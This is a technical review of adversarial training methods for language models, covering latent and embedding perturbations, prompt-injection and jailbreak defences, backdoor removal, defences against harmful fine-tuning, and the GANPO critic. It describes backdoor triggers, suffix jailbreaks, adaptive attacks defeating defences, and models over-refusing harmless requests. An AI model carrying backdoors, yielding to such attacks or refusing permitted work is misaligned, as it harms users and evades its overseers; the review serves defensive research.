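The usual search method is projected gradient descent, which repeats two operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$ and take a step uphill.
2. If $\delta$ is now longer than $\rho$, shrink it to length $\rho$ without changing its direction.

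Suppose the radius is 1 and a step takes $\delta$ to $(0.9, 1.2)$. Now $\delta$ has length 1.5, so the projection scales it back to $(0.6, 0.8)$. Repeating the step allows $\delta$ to follow the curvature of the loss, which SAM's single step does not account for. Each repetition requires another forward and backward pass through the model.

The two best-known versions for language models differ in where they apply the perturbation. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturb the embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens at the model's input. They take ten steps within a radius of 0.05 to 0.3 times the average embedding length, depending on the model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturb the vectors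 passed between layers inside the model. They argue that deeper layers represent more abstract features, so perturbing them can target the unwanted behaviour more directly. They found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, and settled on four evenly spaced layers, each with its own radius.

Neither choice has a theoretical basis. Sheshadri and colleagues searched over radii in every experiment and report that the results depend on the layers, the radius and the dataset. The number of steps may matter less. When Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the ten steps with a single step as long as the radius, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model gained about as much robustness as it had with ten steps but lost slightly more general ability.

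### Untargeted and targeted opponents

The formula above describes an untargeted opponent, which only makes the desired response less likely. A targeted opponent makes a particular harmful response $\tilde y$ more likely:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big).$$

An untargeted perturbation can make a refusal unlikely by reducing the output to gibberish, and training against gibberish teaches the model little about resisting harmful requests. Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted latent adversarial training on Llama-3-8B. The untargeted version protected the model similarly or slightly worse against most attacks and much worse against two, but it did less damage to general abilities. Targeted training also requires examples of the behaviour to prevent.

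### How the perturbation enters a preference loss

A preference pair already contains both responses that a targeted opponent needs. Let $y_w$ be the harmless response and $y_l$ the harmful one. The margin under a perturbation is

$$M_\delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,\delta)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x,\delta)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

In DPO-LAT, the version that Sheshadri and colleagues built on DPO, the opponent minimises the DPO loss with the labels swapped, $-\log\sigma(-\beta M_\delta)$, while the policy minimises the usual loss, $-\log\sigma(\beta M_\delta)$. Lowering the margin always reduces the opponent's loss and raises the policy's, so the targeted attack on a preference pair is also the worst case for DPO. To keep the model useful, DPO-LAT adds an unperturbed DPO loss on pairs about helpfulness.

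Xhonneux and colleagues call their version CAPO and build it on IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(M_\delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big].$$

Xhonneux and colleagues set $\beta = 0.25$, which gives a target margin of 2. The pair weight is $2(2 - M_\delta)$, which falls from 4 at a margin of 0 to zero at a margin of 2, then turns negative and pulls the margin back. They chose IPO because it is less prone to overfitting than DPO, whose weight never reaches zero. Their opponent raises the probability of the harmful response but does not directly lower that of the refusal, so it only approximates the worst case for the margin.

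In both methods, the reference policy receives the unperturbed prompt. Xhonneux and colleagues found that DPO training became unstable when the reference policy received the perturbation as well. Later work on prompt injection gives a reason to prefer the clean prompt. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out that a reference policy given the injected text tends to follow the hidden instructions, so DPO ties the new policy to insecure behaviour. Their loss gives the reference policy the clean text.

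This changes only the pair weights, because the reference probabilities are constants during training. Let $m$ be the scaled margin under ordinary DPO, and let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the injection shifts the reference policy's log-odds towards the bad response. The clean reference multiplies the pair weight by

$$\frac{1+e^{m}}{1+e^{m-\beta\Delta}}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, $m = 0$ and $\Delta = 20$, the factor is 1.76. If the injection has no effect on the reference policy, the factor is 1. Training therefore concentrates on the inputs that most mislead the reference policy. The same algebra applies to perturbed hidden states. In Chen and colleagues' tests, this loss reduced attack success by a factor of 2.4 to 4.6 compared with DPO.

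### The 2024 results

DPO-LAT had its clearest success against backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally until a secret trigger phrase appears in the prompt. Ordinary training has trouble removing the triggered behaviour because the training prompts don't contain the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that other researchers had backdoored and trained them on ordinary preference pairs. A separate reward model scored how safe the answers were when the trigger was present.

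On one model the average score was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after DPO and 2.7 after DPO-LAT. On another it was −4.6, −4.3 and 0.0. In one case DPO strengthened the backdoor. DPO-LAT helped on all five models, and without red-team guesses at the triggers it lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than one percentage point. It probably helps because a trigger shifts the hidden states towards the harmful behaviour, and an adversarial search for such shifts finds similar ones without the trigger phrase. Sheshadri and colleagues have a stronger hypothesis, that latent training can remove the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour, and say their results support it but do not yet confirm it.

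Adding perturbations of the embeddings and deeper layers to ordinary refusal training made Llama-3-8B harder to jailbreak. Attacks that search for a jailbreaking suffix succeeded 19.7% of the time before training, 3.9% after refusal training alone and 0.9% after refusal training with the perturbations. MMLU accuracy was 61.3% with the perturbations, compared with 63.9% for refusal training alone. The measured success rates depend heavily on the grader. One automated attack succeeded against the original model 8.9% of the time according to one grading program and 54.0% according to another, so success rates from different papers are hard to compare.

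CAPO's results looked equally strong. The success rate of suffix attacks fell from 70% to 17.5% on Gemma-2B and from 25% to zero on the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-Mini. IPO without perturbations lowered the Gemma rate by only 2.5 points, or one of the 40 harmful requests in the test set, so the perturbations accounted for nearly all of the gain.

The continuous methods were attractive mainly because they needed much less compute than R2D2, an earlier method that searches for harmful text during training. One update of a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 GPU took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with the continuous methods. Over a full run, CAPO needed about 300 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2.

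### From a vector to a prompt

An attacker who can only type text cannot add an arbitrary vector to an embedding, but can replace tokens, which may move embeddings further than the training perturbations do. If two token embeddings have length 1 and are perpendicular, replacing one with the other moves the embedding by about 1.41, or roughly fourteen times a perturbation radius of 0.1. A suffix adds new tokens, which lie outside the perturbation set. Protection against text attacks therefore has to generalise well beyond the perturbations used in training.

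Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a partial explanation. They study a simplified transformer, without the usual nonlinearities, that reads solved linear-regression examples and predicts the answer to a new one. An embedding matrix $W$ maps each example into the space where training applies its perturbations. At test time, the attacker changes the original examples instead. Fu and Wang prove an upper bound on the error under attack that shrinks as the radius of the training perturbations grows.

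The matrix $W$ maps the original input to the embedding, so a change of length $r$ in the input becomes a change of length at most $\sigma_{\max} r$ in the embedding. Here $\sigma_{\max}$, the largest singular value of $W$, is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. The bound favours matrices whose singular values are neither very large nor very small. Fu and Wang therefore penalise the variance of the singular values, which improved the trade-off between robustness and usefulness on six real language models. The theorem concerns continuous inputs and linear regression, so it doesn't show how large a radius would cover changes of wording.

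Xhonneux and colleagues found that, across several versions of Gemma, the loss under embedding attacks correlated almost perfectly with the loss under suffix attacks ($r = 0.99$, $p = 0.0075$). These figures imply a sample of only about four models, all derived from one original.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported a comparison less favourable to CAPO in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*. They trained Mistral-7B on a standard set of harmlessness comparisons and tested it on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Their own method, APL, uses an opponent that writes prompts.

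| Mistral-7B | Original | DPO | CAPO | APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests that succeed | 56.3% | 32.5% | 33.8% | 11.3% |
| Requests reworded by a model | 46.3% | 33.0% | 27.5% | 16.0% |
| Reworded with the help of past successes | 43.8% | 33.8% | 40.0% | 23.8% |
| Searched suffixes | 67.5% | 58.8% | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Harmless requests refused | 20.0% | 29.3% | 28.7% | 40.9% |

CAPO beat DPO on two of the four attacks and lost on the other two. On Llama-3-8B, suffix attacks succeeded 23.2% of the time after CAPO training, up from 16.3% for the original model. Wang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and CAPO is sensitive to its radius, so a more careful search for the radius might have improved its results. The training data also differed. Xhonneux and colleagues had trained on harmful requests from HarmBench itself, and the close resemblance in style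 between these and the test requests probably contributed to their gains.

### Opponents that write prompts

APL gives up the radius and lets a second language model rewrite each training prompt. From eight rewritten versions it picks the one with the highest value of

$$R(x') = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x')}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x')} - \alpha \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x')}.$$

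When $\alpha = 1$, this is the DPO margin with its sign reversed. The policy then takes a DPO step on the chosen prompt. The attacking model also trains with DPO, on pairs of its most and least effective rewrites, so it adapts as the policy improves. With a fixed attacker, plain harmful requests succeeded 31.3% of the time, compared with 11.3% for full APL.

The score needs no separate harmfulness classifier, and every prompt the policy trains on is real text. However, a search of only eight samples may miss the worst prompt. The best value of $\alpha$ is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues report win rates of 71.7%, 83.3% and 71.7% for $\alpha$ at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, but they judged only 60 prompts, so the apparent peak at 0.2 reflects a difference of seven answers.

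To defend against prompt injection, Chen and colleagues searched harder for strong attacks, training on the strongest of 240 candidate injections per example. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, an adaptive attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded 8.8% of the time against their defence, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence trained with DPO on a fixed template of text attacks. Both the stronger training attacks and the new loss contributed to the improvement. Across three adaptive attacks, the stronger training attacks alone cut success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5 compared with Meta-SecAlign.

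Meta-SecAlign also shows that tests with fixed attacks can overstate a model's robustness. Its developers reported that fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, but adaptive attacks later succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 2024 experiments on latent training included attacks that optimise against the trained model, but these were weaker than the 2026 attacks.

*MixAT* (2025) combines the two kinds of attack by adding some text attacks to training with embedding perturbations. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT's compute requirements as comparable to CAPO's.

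### Robustness to rewording

Rewording a question can worsen a model's answer, a milder problem than a jailbreak but one that affects every user. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, used latent adversarial training to address it. They compared Llama-2-13B's hidden states for 100 questions and ten paraphrases of each. The hidden states of the paraphrase with the worst answer tended to be further from those of the original question than other paraphrases' were. This distance correlated modestly (0.36) with the drop in answer quality.

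Their method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, reverses the usual inner problem. The opponent makes the perturbation as long as possible while keeping the loss on the correct answer nearly unchanged, on the theory that a paraphrase preserves meaning and should therefore preserve the loss:

$$\max_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |L_\delta - L_0| \le \epsilon.$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss without the perturbation, $L_\delta$ is the loss with it, and $\epsilon$ is the permitted difference between them. Projection cannot enforce this limit on the loss, so Fu and Barez turn the limit into a penalty $\lambda(|L_\delta - L_0| - \epsilon)$. The multiplier $\lambda$ grows when the perturbation raises the loss by more than $\epsilon$ and shrinks otherwise. The outer loop then trains the model to answer correctly despite the perturbation, alongside some ordinary fine-tuning.

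A judge model compared the answers with GPT-4's answer to the original question:

| Model and win rate | Ordinary fine-tuning | Untargeted latent training | Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, worst wording | 1.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, average | 15.4% | 15.0% | 15.5% |
| Mistral-7B, worst wording | 0.0% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Mistral-7B, average | 12.6% | 12.1% | 14.1% |
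| Llama-2-13B, worst wording | 0.0% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-2-13B, average | 13.2% | 13.8% | 14.1% |

The worst-case gains are tiny in absolute terms, and some may be smaller than the noise. In a separate ablation, the same method on Llama-3-8B scored 5.0% for the worst wording instead of 2.0%. The Llama-2 figures come from only 40 questions. On Llama-3-8B, the win rate for the original wording fell from 15.1% to 12.6%. When Fu and Barez applied DPO afterwards, the average win rate was 31.5%, against 24.6% for DPO after ordinary fine-tuning. The worst case rose only from 4.8% to 5.1%.

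### Hidden states that no prompt produces

Fu and Barez also tracked the length of the perturbation during the inner loop, with $\epsilon$ at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. It kept growing at about the same rate under all three limits. Only the multiplier changed with the limit, rising under the tightest and falling under the loosest. A plausible explanation is that the hidden space contains many directions that hardly affect the loss, so the perturbation can grow large along them. The constraint does not ensure that the perturbed hidden state corresponds to a real paraphrase.

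A related problem is that an ordinary radius sets the same limit in every direction, although hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. If their standard deviation is 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another, a radius of 1 allows a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation in the first direction and ten standard deviations in the second. The opponent can therefore push the model into states that no text would produce, but cannot reproduce some shifts that ordinary text often causes.

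Sheshadri and colleagues tried to correct this by measuring the perturbation in units of the natural variation along each direction. When they tested this on making a model forget the Harry Potter books, the model forgot less of the books but kept more of its general abilities. They also changed which parameters they trained, so the cause isn't certain. GANPO trains a critic of hidden states instead of perturbing them.

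Training within a radius also doesn't cover larger perturbations. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on the embedding attack, it broke every model, including the adversarially trained ones. Some text attacks absent from training also succeeded. On Mistral-7B, one succeeded 77.5% of the time after training, down from 90%.

### Refusing harmless requests

The outer loop rewards refusal throughout a region around each harmful prompt. If the hidden states of a harmless prompt fall inside that region, the model learns to refuse it too, and a larger radius makes this more likely. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven Gemma models with different radii and values of $\beta$. The models ranged from very robust but useless to slightly less robust than the original.

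They also wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as the harmful training data. Phi-3-Mini answered 97.5% of them before training and 90% after CAPO. After CAT, a related method that replaces the IPO loss with separate terms for the safe and harmful answers, it answered 65%. A Zephyr model trained with R2D2 answered 42.5%. That model refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when the request began with "Could you please", so it had partly learned to refuse requests because of their grammatical form.

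Standard benchmarks can miss this because evaluators often run them without the chat format in which the model learned to refuse. In that format, a Zephyr model trained with CAT refused 217 of 5,700 MMLU questions.

False refusals can also rise when the perturbations are real text. APL, the strongest defence in the comparison on Mistral-7B, raised that model's false refusal rate from 20.0% to 40.9%. This may be because a rewrite can lose the harmful part of the request while the preferred response remains a refusal. On Llama-3-8B, which already refused 44.0% of these harmless requests, APL raised the rate only to 45.6%.

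### Protection against later fine-tuning

Hidden states can also shift when someone changes the model. Companies let customers fine-tune aligned models on their own data, and a small share of harmful examples in that data can undo the safety training. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) observed that such fine-tuning shifts the hidden states the model computes for its original safety examples. Their defence, Vaccine, therefore trains the model, before customers fine-tune it, to give safe answers even when its hidden states shift.

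It applies SAM's one-step perturbation to the hidden states of every layer at once. With $g_l$ as the gradient of the safety loss with respect to the hidden states of layer $l$, the perturbation is

$$\delta_l = \rho\,\frac{g_l}{\sqrt{\sum_k \|g_k\|^2}}.$$

Vaccine computes the training gradient in a second pass with these perturbations in place, which roughly doubles the compute, as in SAM. It trains the model to imitate safe answers, without preference pairs, and the perturbations are untargeted. Their size is limited to a set radius, but later fine-tuning has no such limit, so more steps or a higher learning rate can move the hidden states further than the perturbations did in training.

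Its successors changed both the location and the form of the perturbation. T-Vaccine perturbs only the layers that seem most important for safety, which saves memory. Booster, from Huang and colleagues, simulates the attack itself. With $h(\theta)$ as the loss on harmful examples, it penalises the amount by which one step of harmful fine-tuning would lower that loss:

$$h(\theta) - h\Big(\theta - \alpha\frac{\nabla h}{\|\nabla h\|}\Big) \approx \alpha\,\|\nabla h(\theta)\|.$$

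To first order, this is the same penalty on gradient length that SAM implies, applied to the harmful loss. It makes the first step of an attack less effective but doesn't directly control the effect of much later steps.

Sheshadri and colleagues measured something similar for unlearning, which tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. They briefly retrained the models on two examples of the removed material. This closed 74.7% of the performance gap to the original model when unlearning had used no latent perturbations, and still closed 59.9% when it had. Late in 2024, Qi and colleagues showed that small changes to the fine-tuning set-up could defeat two other defences against harmful fine-tuning, RepNoise and TAR, which had looked durable in their developers' own tests.

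## GANPO: a trained critic that keeps hidden states near the reference model's

*Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced GANPO, which also works on hidden states but doesn't perturb them. GANPO trains a small extra network, called the discriminator or critic, to distinguish the policy's final-layer hidden states from the reference policy's. The policy trains on its usual preference loss while also learning to make its states harder to distinguish. The name comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which an image generator is trained to produce images that a critic can't distinguish from real photographs.

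GANPO trains a classifier to separate the policy's hidden states from the reference model's as well as possible. The models actually produce both sets of states, so GANPO has no perturbation radius, unlike latent adversarial training, whose opponent searches for a harmful shift to the states. If no such classifier can tell the two sets apart, the policy resembles the reference policy, but nothing in the objective makes it behave well when its states or parameters change slightly. GANPO's purpose is therefore closer to that of the KL penalty than to that of the other methods that use an opponent.

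### Distance between tokens and distance between meanings

The KL penalty compares the probabilities that two models give to the same tokens and takes no account of what the tokens mean. Suppose a model has three possible replies to a greeting:

| Reply | Reference policy | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | 90% | 9% | 90% |
| "Hi" | 9% | 90% | 1% |
| An insult | 1% | 1% | 9% |

KL divergence can be a poor measure of how much the meaning of a policy's outputs has changed. Policy A has only swapped two synonyms, yet its divergence from the reference policy is 1.87, compared with 0.18 for Policy B, which insults people nine times as often as the reference does. Jiang and colleagues make a similar point about single sentences. As a string of tokens, "Hi there" has almost nothing in common with "Good morning to you" and is one letter away from "Hit there", but the two greetings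 lie close together in hidden-state space.

That comparison involves two texts and one model. GANPO compares two models on one text, so the closeness of paraphrases doesn't carry over automatically. The final layer is also an awkward place to look for it. Leaving aside some details of scaling, a model scores each token by multiplying the final state $h$ with that token's output vector $w$, which gives

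$$\log\frac{p(\text{Hello})}{p(\text{Hi})} = (w_{\text{Hello}} - w_{\text{Hi}})\cdot h.$$

This quantity must fall by about 4.6 to get from the reference policy to policy A. If the output vectors stay fixed, $h$ must move by at least $4.6/\|w_{\text{Hello}} - w_{\text{Hi}}\|$, so the minimum move is larger when the two vectors are more alike. Swapping synonyms can therefore take a larger shift in the final layer than swapping unrelated words. A critic that reads the whole response might learn to ignore such shifts, but confirming this would require experiments.

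Another way to account for meaning is to replace KL with a Wasserstein distance, as Na, Na and colleagues (2026) do in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*. This distance depends on how much probability moves from one token to another and how different those tokens are. If "Hello" is 0.05 from "Hi" and 1 from the insult, policy A is at distance 0.04 and policy B at 0.08, so policy A is now correctly ranked as closer. Na and colleagues turn a smoothed version of this distance into penalties on the reward so that standard reinforcement learning can handle it. They report better results than with KL and related divergences. GANPO, by contrast, works with offline losses such as DPO and needs no separate reward.

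### Measuring a divergence with a classifier

Let $p_\theta$ be the distribution of the policy's hidden states over the texts in the dataset, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the same for the reference policy. Jiang and colleagues add a penalty to any preference loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{D}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}).$$

KL would be the obvious choice for $\mathbb{D}$, but it requires the probability density of each state, and a network produces states without any formula for their density. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which averages the KL of each distribution from their equal mixture, avoids the problem because it has a second, equivalent form:

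$$2\,\mathrm{JSD} = \log 4 + \sup_D \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[\log D(h)] + \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\log(1 - D(h))]\Big\}.$$

Here $D$ is a classifier that outputs the probability that a state came from the reference policy. The formula contains only averages over sampled states. If the two distributions are identical, the best classifier always outputs one half, so the expression in braces equals $-\log 4$ and the JSD is zero. The JSD reaches its maximum of $\log 2$ when the distributions never overlap, because a perfect classifier then brings the expression in braces to zero.

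Suppose there are only two kinds of state. The reference policy produces them 80% and 20% of the time, and the policy being trained produces each 50% of the time. The best classifier outputs $0.8/1.3 = 0.62$ for the first kind and $0.2/0.7 = 0.29$ for the second. The expression in braces is then −1.28, and twice the JSD is 0.10. Any worse classifier gives a smaller number, so a weak critic underestimates how far the policy has moved.

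GANs trained with this formula are notoriously unstable. GANPO uses a variant from Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, the relativistic average GAN, in which the critic gives each state a score $C(h)$ and compares it with the average score of the other group. For two groups of states $a$ and $b$ with average scores $m_a$ and $m_b$, the critic's loss for ranking $a$ above $b$ is

$$B(a,b) = -\mathbb{E}_a\big[\log\sigma(C(h) - m_b)\big] - \mathbb{E}_b\big[\log\sigma(m_a - C(h))\big].$$

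Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The quantity $\log 4 - \min_C B(h_{\text{ref}}, h_\theta)$ is again a proper divergence, zero only when the two distributions agree. Jiang and colleagues leave out the $\log 4$, which makes their expression negative when the distributions agree, but a constant has no effect on training. If every reference state scores 2 and every policy state scores 1, $B$ is 0.63, so the divergence is at least 0.76.

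The policy trains against $B$ with the average scores held constant. For one of its states, the gradient is

$$-\,\sigma\big(C(h) - m_{\text{ref}}\big)\,\nabla_\theta C(h),$$

which pushes the state towards a higher score. The push has weight 0.5 when the state scores as high as the average reference state, 0.27 when it scores 1 lower, and 0.007 when it scores 5 lower. The regulariser therefore pulls least on the states that the critic recognises most easily, whereas a KL penalty tends to pull harder as the policy moves away. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out this weakness when they introduced GANs in 2014. GANPO has some protection against it. The policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, so at first there is nothing to recognise. The critic also learns at half the policy's rate, and a constraint on the size of some of its weight matrices discourages extreme scores.

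### Four sets of states and two critics

For each preference pair, GANPO runs both models over both responses and keeps four sets of final-layer states: $h^+_{\text{ref}}$ and $h^+_\theta$ for the chosen response, $h^-_{\text{ref}}$ and $h^-_\theta$ for the rejected one. Jiang and colleagues train one critic for each kind of response, on the grounds that good and bad responses may occupy regions of different shape, which a single critic could not separate. The critics minimise

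$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}} = B_{\text{pos}}(h^+_{\text{ref}}, h^+_\theta) + B_{\text{pos}}(h^+_\theta, h^-_{\text{ref}}),$$
$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}} = B_{\text{neg}}(h^-_{\text{ref}}, h^-_\theta) + B_{\text{neg}}(h^-_\theta, h^+_{\text{ref}}).$$

The positive critic thus learns to score the reference policy's chosen states highest, the policy's chosen states in the middle and the reference policy's rejected states lowest. The negative critic learns the same ordering with chosen and rejected swapped. The policy minimises its preference loss minus $\lambda$ times the first term of each line.

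Each training step has three parts:

1. Run the policy and the frozen reference policy over a batch of pairs and collect the final-layer states.
2. Score the states, update the running averages of the scores, and take one training step on each critic.
3. Hold the critics fixed and take one step on the policy, using the preference loss plus the adversarial term.

Each critic is a small transformer, with two layers for a 2-billion-parameter policy and four for an 8-billion-parameter one. It takes the hidden states of the whole sequence as input, averages its outputs over the tokens and produces one score. Jiang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 throughout.

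The second term in each critic's loss makes GANPO partly a second source of preference training. When the policy is still identical to the reference policy, a critic trained only on the first term would give all chosen states the same score and provide no gradient to the policy. The second term also trains the positive critic to score chosen responses above rejected ones, so its score still varies between states when the two models agree. The resulting gradient moves the policy's states for chosen responses towards ones that look more typical of chosen responses than the reference policy's own. The negative critic pushes the states for rejected responses the other way. The divergence in the formula therefore describes GANPO only approximately.

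Jiang and colleagues found that GANPO's margins were larger than those of DPO and SimPO throughout training, which fits this reading, since a method that merely held the policy back should shrink its margins. They take the larger margins as a sign of more effective learning, but because of overoptimisation, a larger margin on the training loss isn't evidence of better answers.

### Results on open-ended instructions

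Jiang and colleagues added GANPO to DPO and SimPO on two instruction-tuned models and tested the results on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and loss | Win rate, without and with GANPO | Length-controlled win rate, without and with GANPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, DPO | 22.76% → 24.17% | 27.79% → 29.69% |
| Gemma2-2B, SimPO | 30.66% → 31.37% | 36.03% → 36.74% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 33.90% → 35.23% | 32.34% → 33.87% |
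| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 44.09% → 46.11% | 48.31% → 50.48% |

GANPO raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.71 to 2.17 points. (The paper's text gives the gain over DPO on Gemma as 1.41 points, but that is the gain in raw win rate; the length-controlled gain is 1.90.) Replacing DPO with SimPO, without a critic, raised the length-controlled win rate by 8 points on Gemma and 16 on Llama, so the choice of loss mattered far more than adding the critic.

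Jiang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars in the main text or the appendix. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so chance alone moves a single win rate by about 1.5 points. Comparing two models on the same prompts cancels some of that noise, but differences between training runs would add more. All four comparisons favour GANPO, which is mildly encouraging. If the critic made no difference, four independent comparisons would all favour GANPO one time in sixteen.

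The gain also depends on the design of the critic. On Gemma with DPO, Jiang and colleagues tried two simpler ones:

| Critic | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | 22.76% | 27.79% |
| Fixed squared-error critic | 22.96% | 27.03% |
| Small feed-forward network | 22.66% | 27.52% |
| Transformer | 24.17% | 29.69% |

Neither simple critic improved the length-controlled score. Jiang and colleagues conclude that an effective critic must read the response as a whole. They may be right, but the result is also evidence against the simplest version of their argument, that keeping hidden states near the reference model's helps in itself. Training the transformer critic without the terms that compare chosen with rejected responses would show how much of its gain comes from the extra preference signal.

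On four other tests, GANPO and DPO were practically equal. Gemma scored 48.67% with GANPO and 48.37% with DPO on GSM8K's maths problems, a difference of about four problems, and the scores for general knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness differed by less than 0.4 points. Average answer lengths on AlpacaEval changed by at most five characters, although the paper credits GANPO with controlling verbosity. A plot of win rates by length gives that claim some support, since DPO's win rate declines on longer responses and GANPO's holds steady.

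How much GANPO lengthens training depends on the loss. DPO already runs the reference policy on every batch, so adding the critics lengthened training by only 4% on Gemma and 5% on Llama. SimPO has no reference policy, but GANPO needs one, so training took 50% longer on Gemma and 34% longer on Llama.

### Random sampling as a test of robustness

Jiang and colleagues claim that GANPO is more robust to noise, meaning randomness in generating text. They did not test robustness to wrong labels, jailbreaks or later fine-tuning. Sampling temperature controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens. At zero the model always picks the most likely token, and at high temperatures its text starts to become incoherent. One unlikely token can lead the model into text unlike anything in its training data, so a high temperature is a rough stand-in for unfamiliar inputs.

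On AlpacaEval prompts, GANPO's answers beat DPO's 51.75%, 51.12%, 52.62% and 54.12% of the time at four rising temperatures. With about 800 prompts, two equally good models would typically produce a win rate within 1.8 points of 50%, so only the last figure stands out. At that temperature, both models had largely broken down. The average reward of their answers had dropped from above 6 to about −6, so the comparison was between two sets of poor answers. The judge, Skywork-Reward-V2, is an 8-billion-parameter reward model that was not used to train the policies, but it can still misjudge answers and was not designed to grade garbled text.

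IFEval is a better test because a program can check its instructions, such as a required number of words, without a judge. Both models followed 48% of them at the lowest temperature. As the temperature rose, DPO's accuracy fell to 44%, 39% and 21%, and GANPO's to 46%, 43% and 23%. The widest gap is 4 points, or about 22 of the benchmark's 541 prompts, and it narrows to 2 points at the highest temperature, although Jiang and colleagues call the contrast stark. GANPO scored higher at all three higher temperatures, so it may well slow the decline a little, but these numbers don't show that it prevents one.

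### The critic as a judge of quality

If the critic has learned to recognise the hidden states of good responses, its scores should partly reflect response quality. To test this, Jiang and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on the Gemma model and compared its scores and the critic's with Skywork's on responses sampled at very high temperatures.

| Sampling temperature | Correlation of the critic with Skywork | Correlation of the learned reward model with Skywork |
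|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| 2.0 | 0.52 | −0.50 |

At temperature 2.0, the learned reward model tended to give higher scores to the responses that Skywork rated worse, while the critic's scores still tended to agree with Skywork's. A plausible reason is that garbled text produces unusual hidden states, which a critic trained on the reference policy's states for real responses will score low. A reward model trained on pairs of fluent answers has had little garbled text in its training data.

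Jiang and colleagues describe the reward model's failure as reward hacking, but this test didn't optimise a policy against the reward model. Each response was a single random sample, so the experiment measures how accurate the two scores are on strange text. It doesn't show whether the critic would stay reliable if a policy searched for responses that it overrates, as in the gold-reward experiments of Gao and colleagues. Recognising gibberish is also easier than ranking two fluent answers, the usual task in preference training, and the comparison doesn't include ordinary temperatures. Even at a temperature of 1.5, the critic's score accounts for only about a third of the variation in Skywork's.

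### Inheriting the reference policy's flaws

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the method's main limitation. The reference policy's hidden states define the target, which keeps the critic's task stable but also restricts how the policy can change. If the reference policy is badly misaligned, GANPO may keep the trained policy too close to it.

If the reference policy has learned to agree with users' mistakes, preference pairs that favour honest corrections will move the trained policy's hidden states away from the reference policy's, and the adversarial term will resist that move. A backdoor would be even harder to remove, because neither the preference loss nor the critic would act on the states its trigger produces.

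Penalties in token space have the same weakness. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, note that DPO's pull towards its reference policy can lead to poor results when that policy isn't optimal. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) finds the problem most serious when good behaviour lies outside what the reference policy normally produces. Its remedy, DAR, penalises KL divergence from both the original reference policy $\pi_0$ and the current policy $\pi_t$. The effective target is a blend of the two, proportional to $\pi_0^{\,1-a}\,\pi_t^{\,a}$ with $a$ between 0 and 1. This target moves as $\pi_t$ improves, whereas GANPO's stays fixed throughout training.

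Another option is to give the critic a different target. *Beyond SFT-to-RL* (2026), which deals with models that handle images as well as text, trains its critic to score high-quality demonstrations above the policy's own responses. It drops the KL penalty because the aim is to correct drift caused by imitation training, and keeping the policy close to the drifted model would work against that. The policy then depends on the quality of the demonstrations instead of that of an earlier model.

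That critic also receives text that the policy has just written. GANPO's critics receive only the responses in the dataset, so a policy's hidden states could look normal on those responses while its own answers still go wrong. Jiang and colleagues suggest an online version as future work. *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, by Cheng, Yang and colleagues, offers a precedent. It trains a language model and a reward model against each other in turns, so that the reward model adapts to the policy's new responses.

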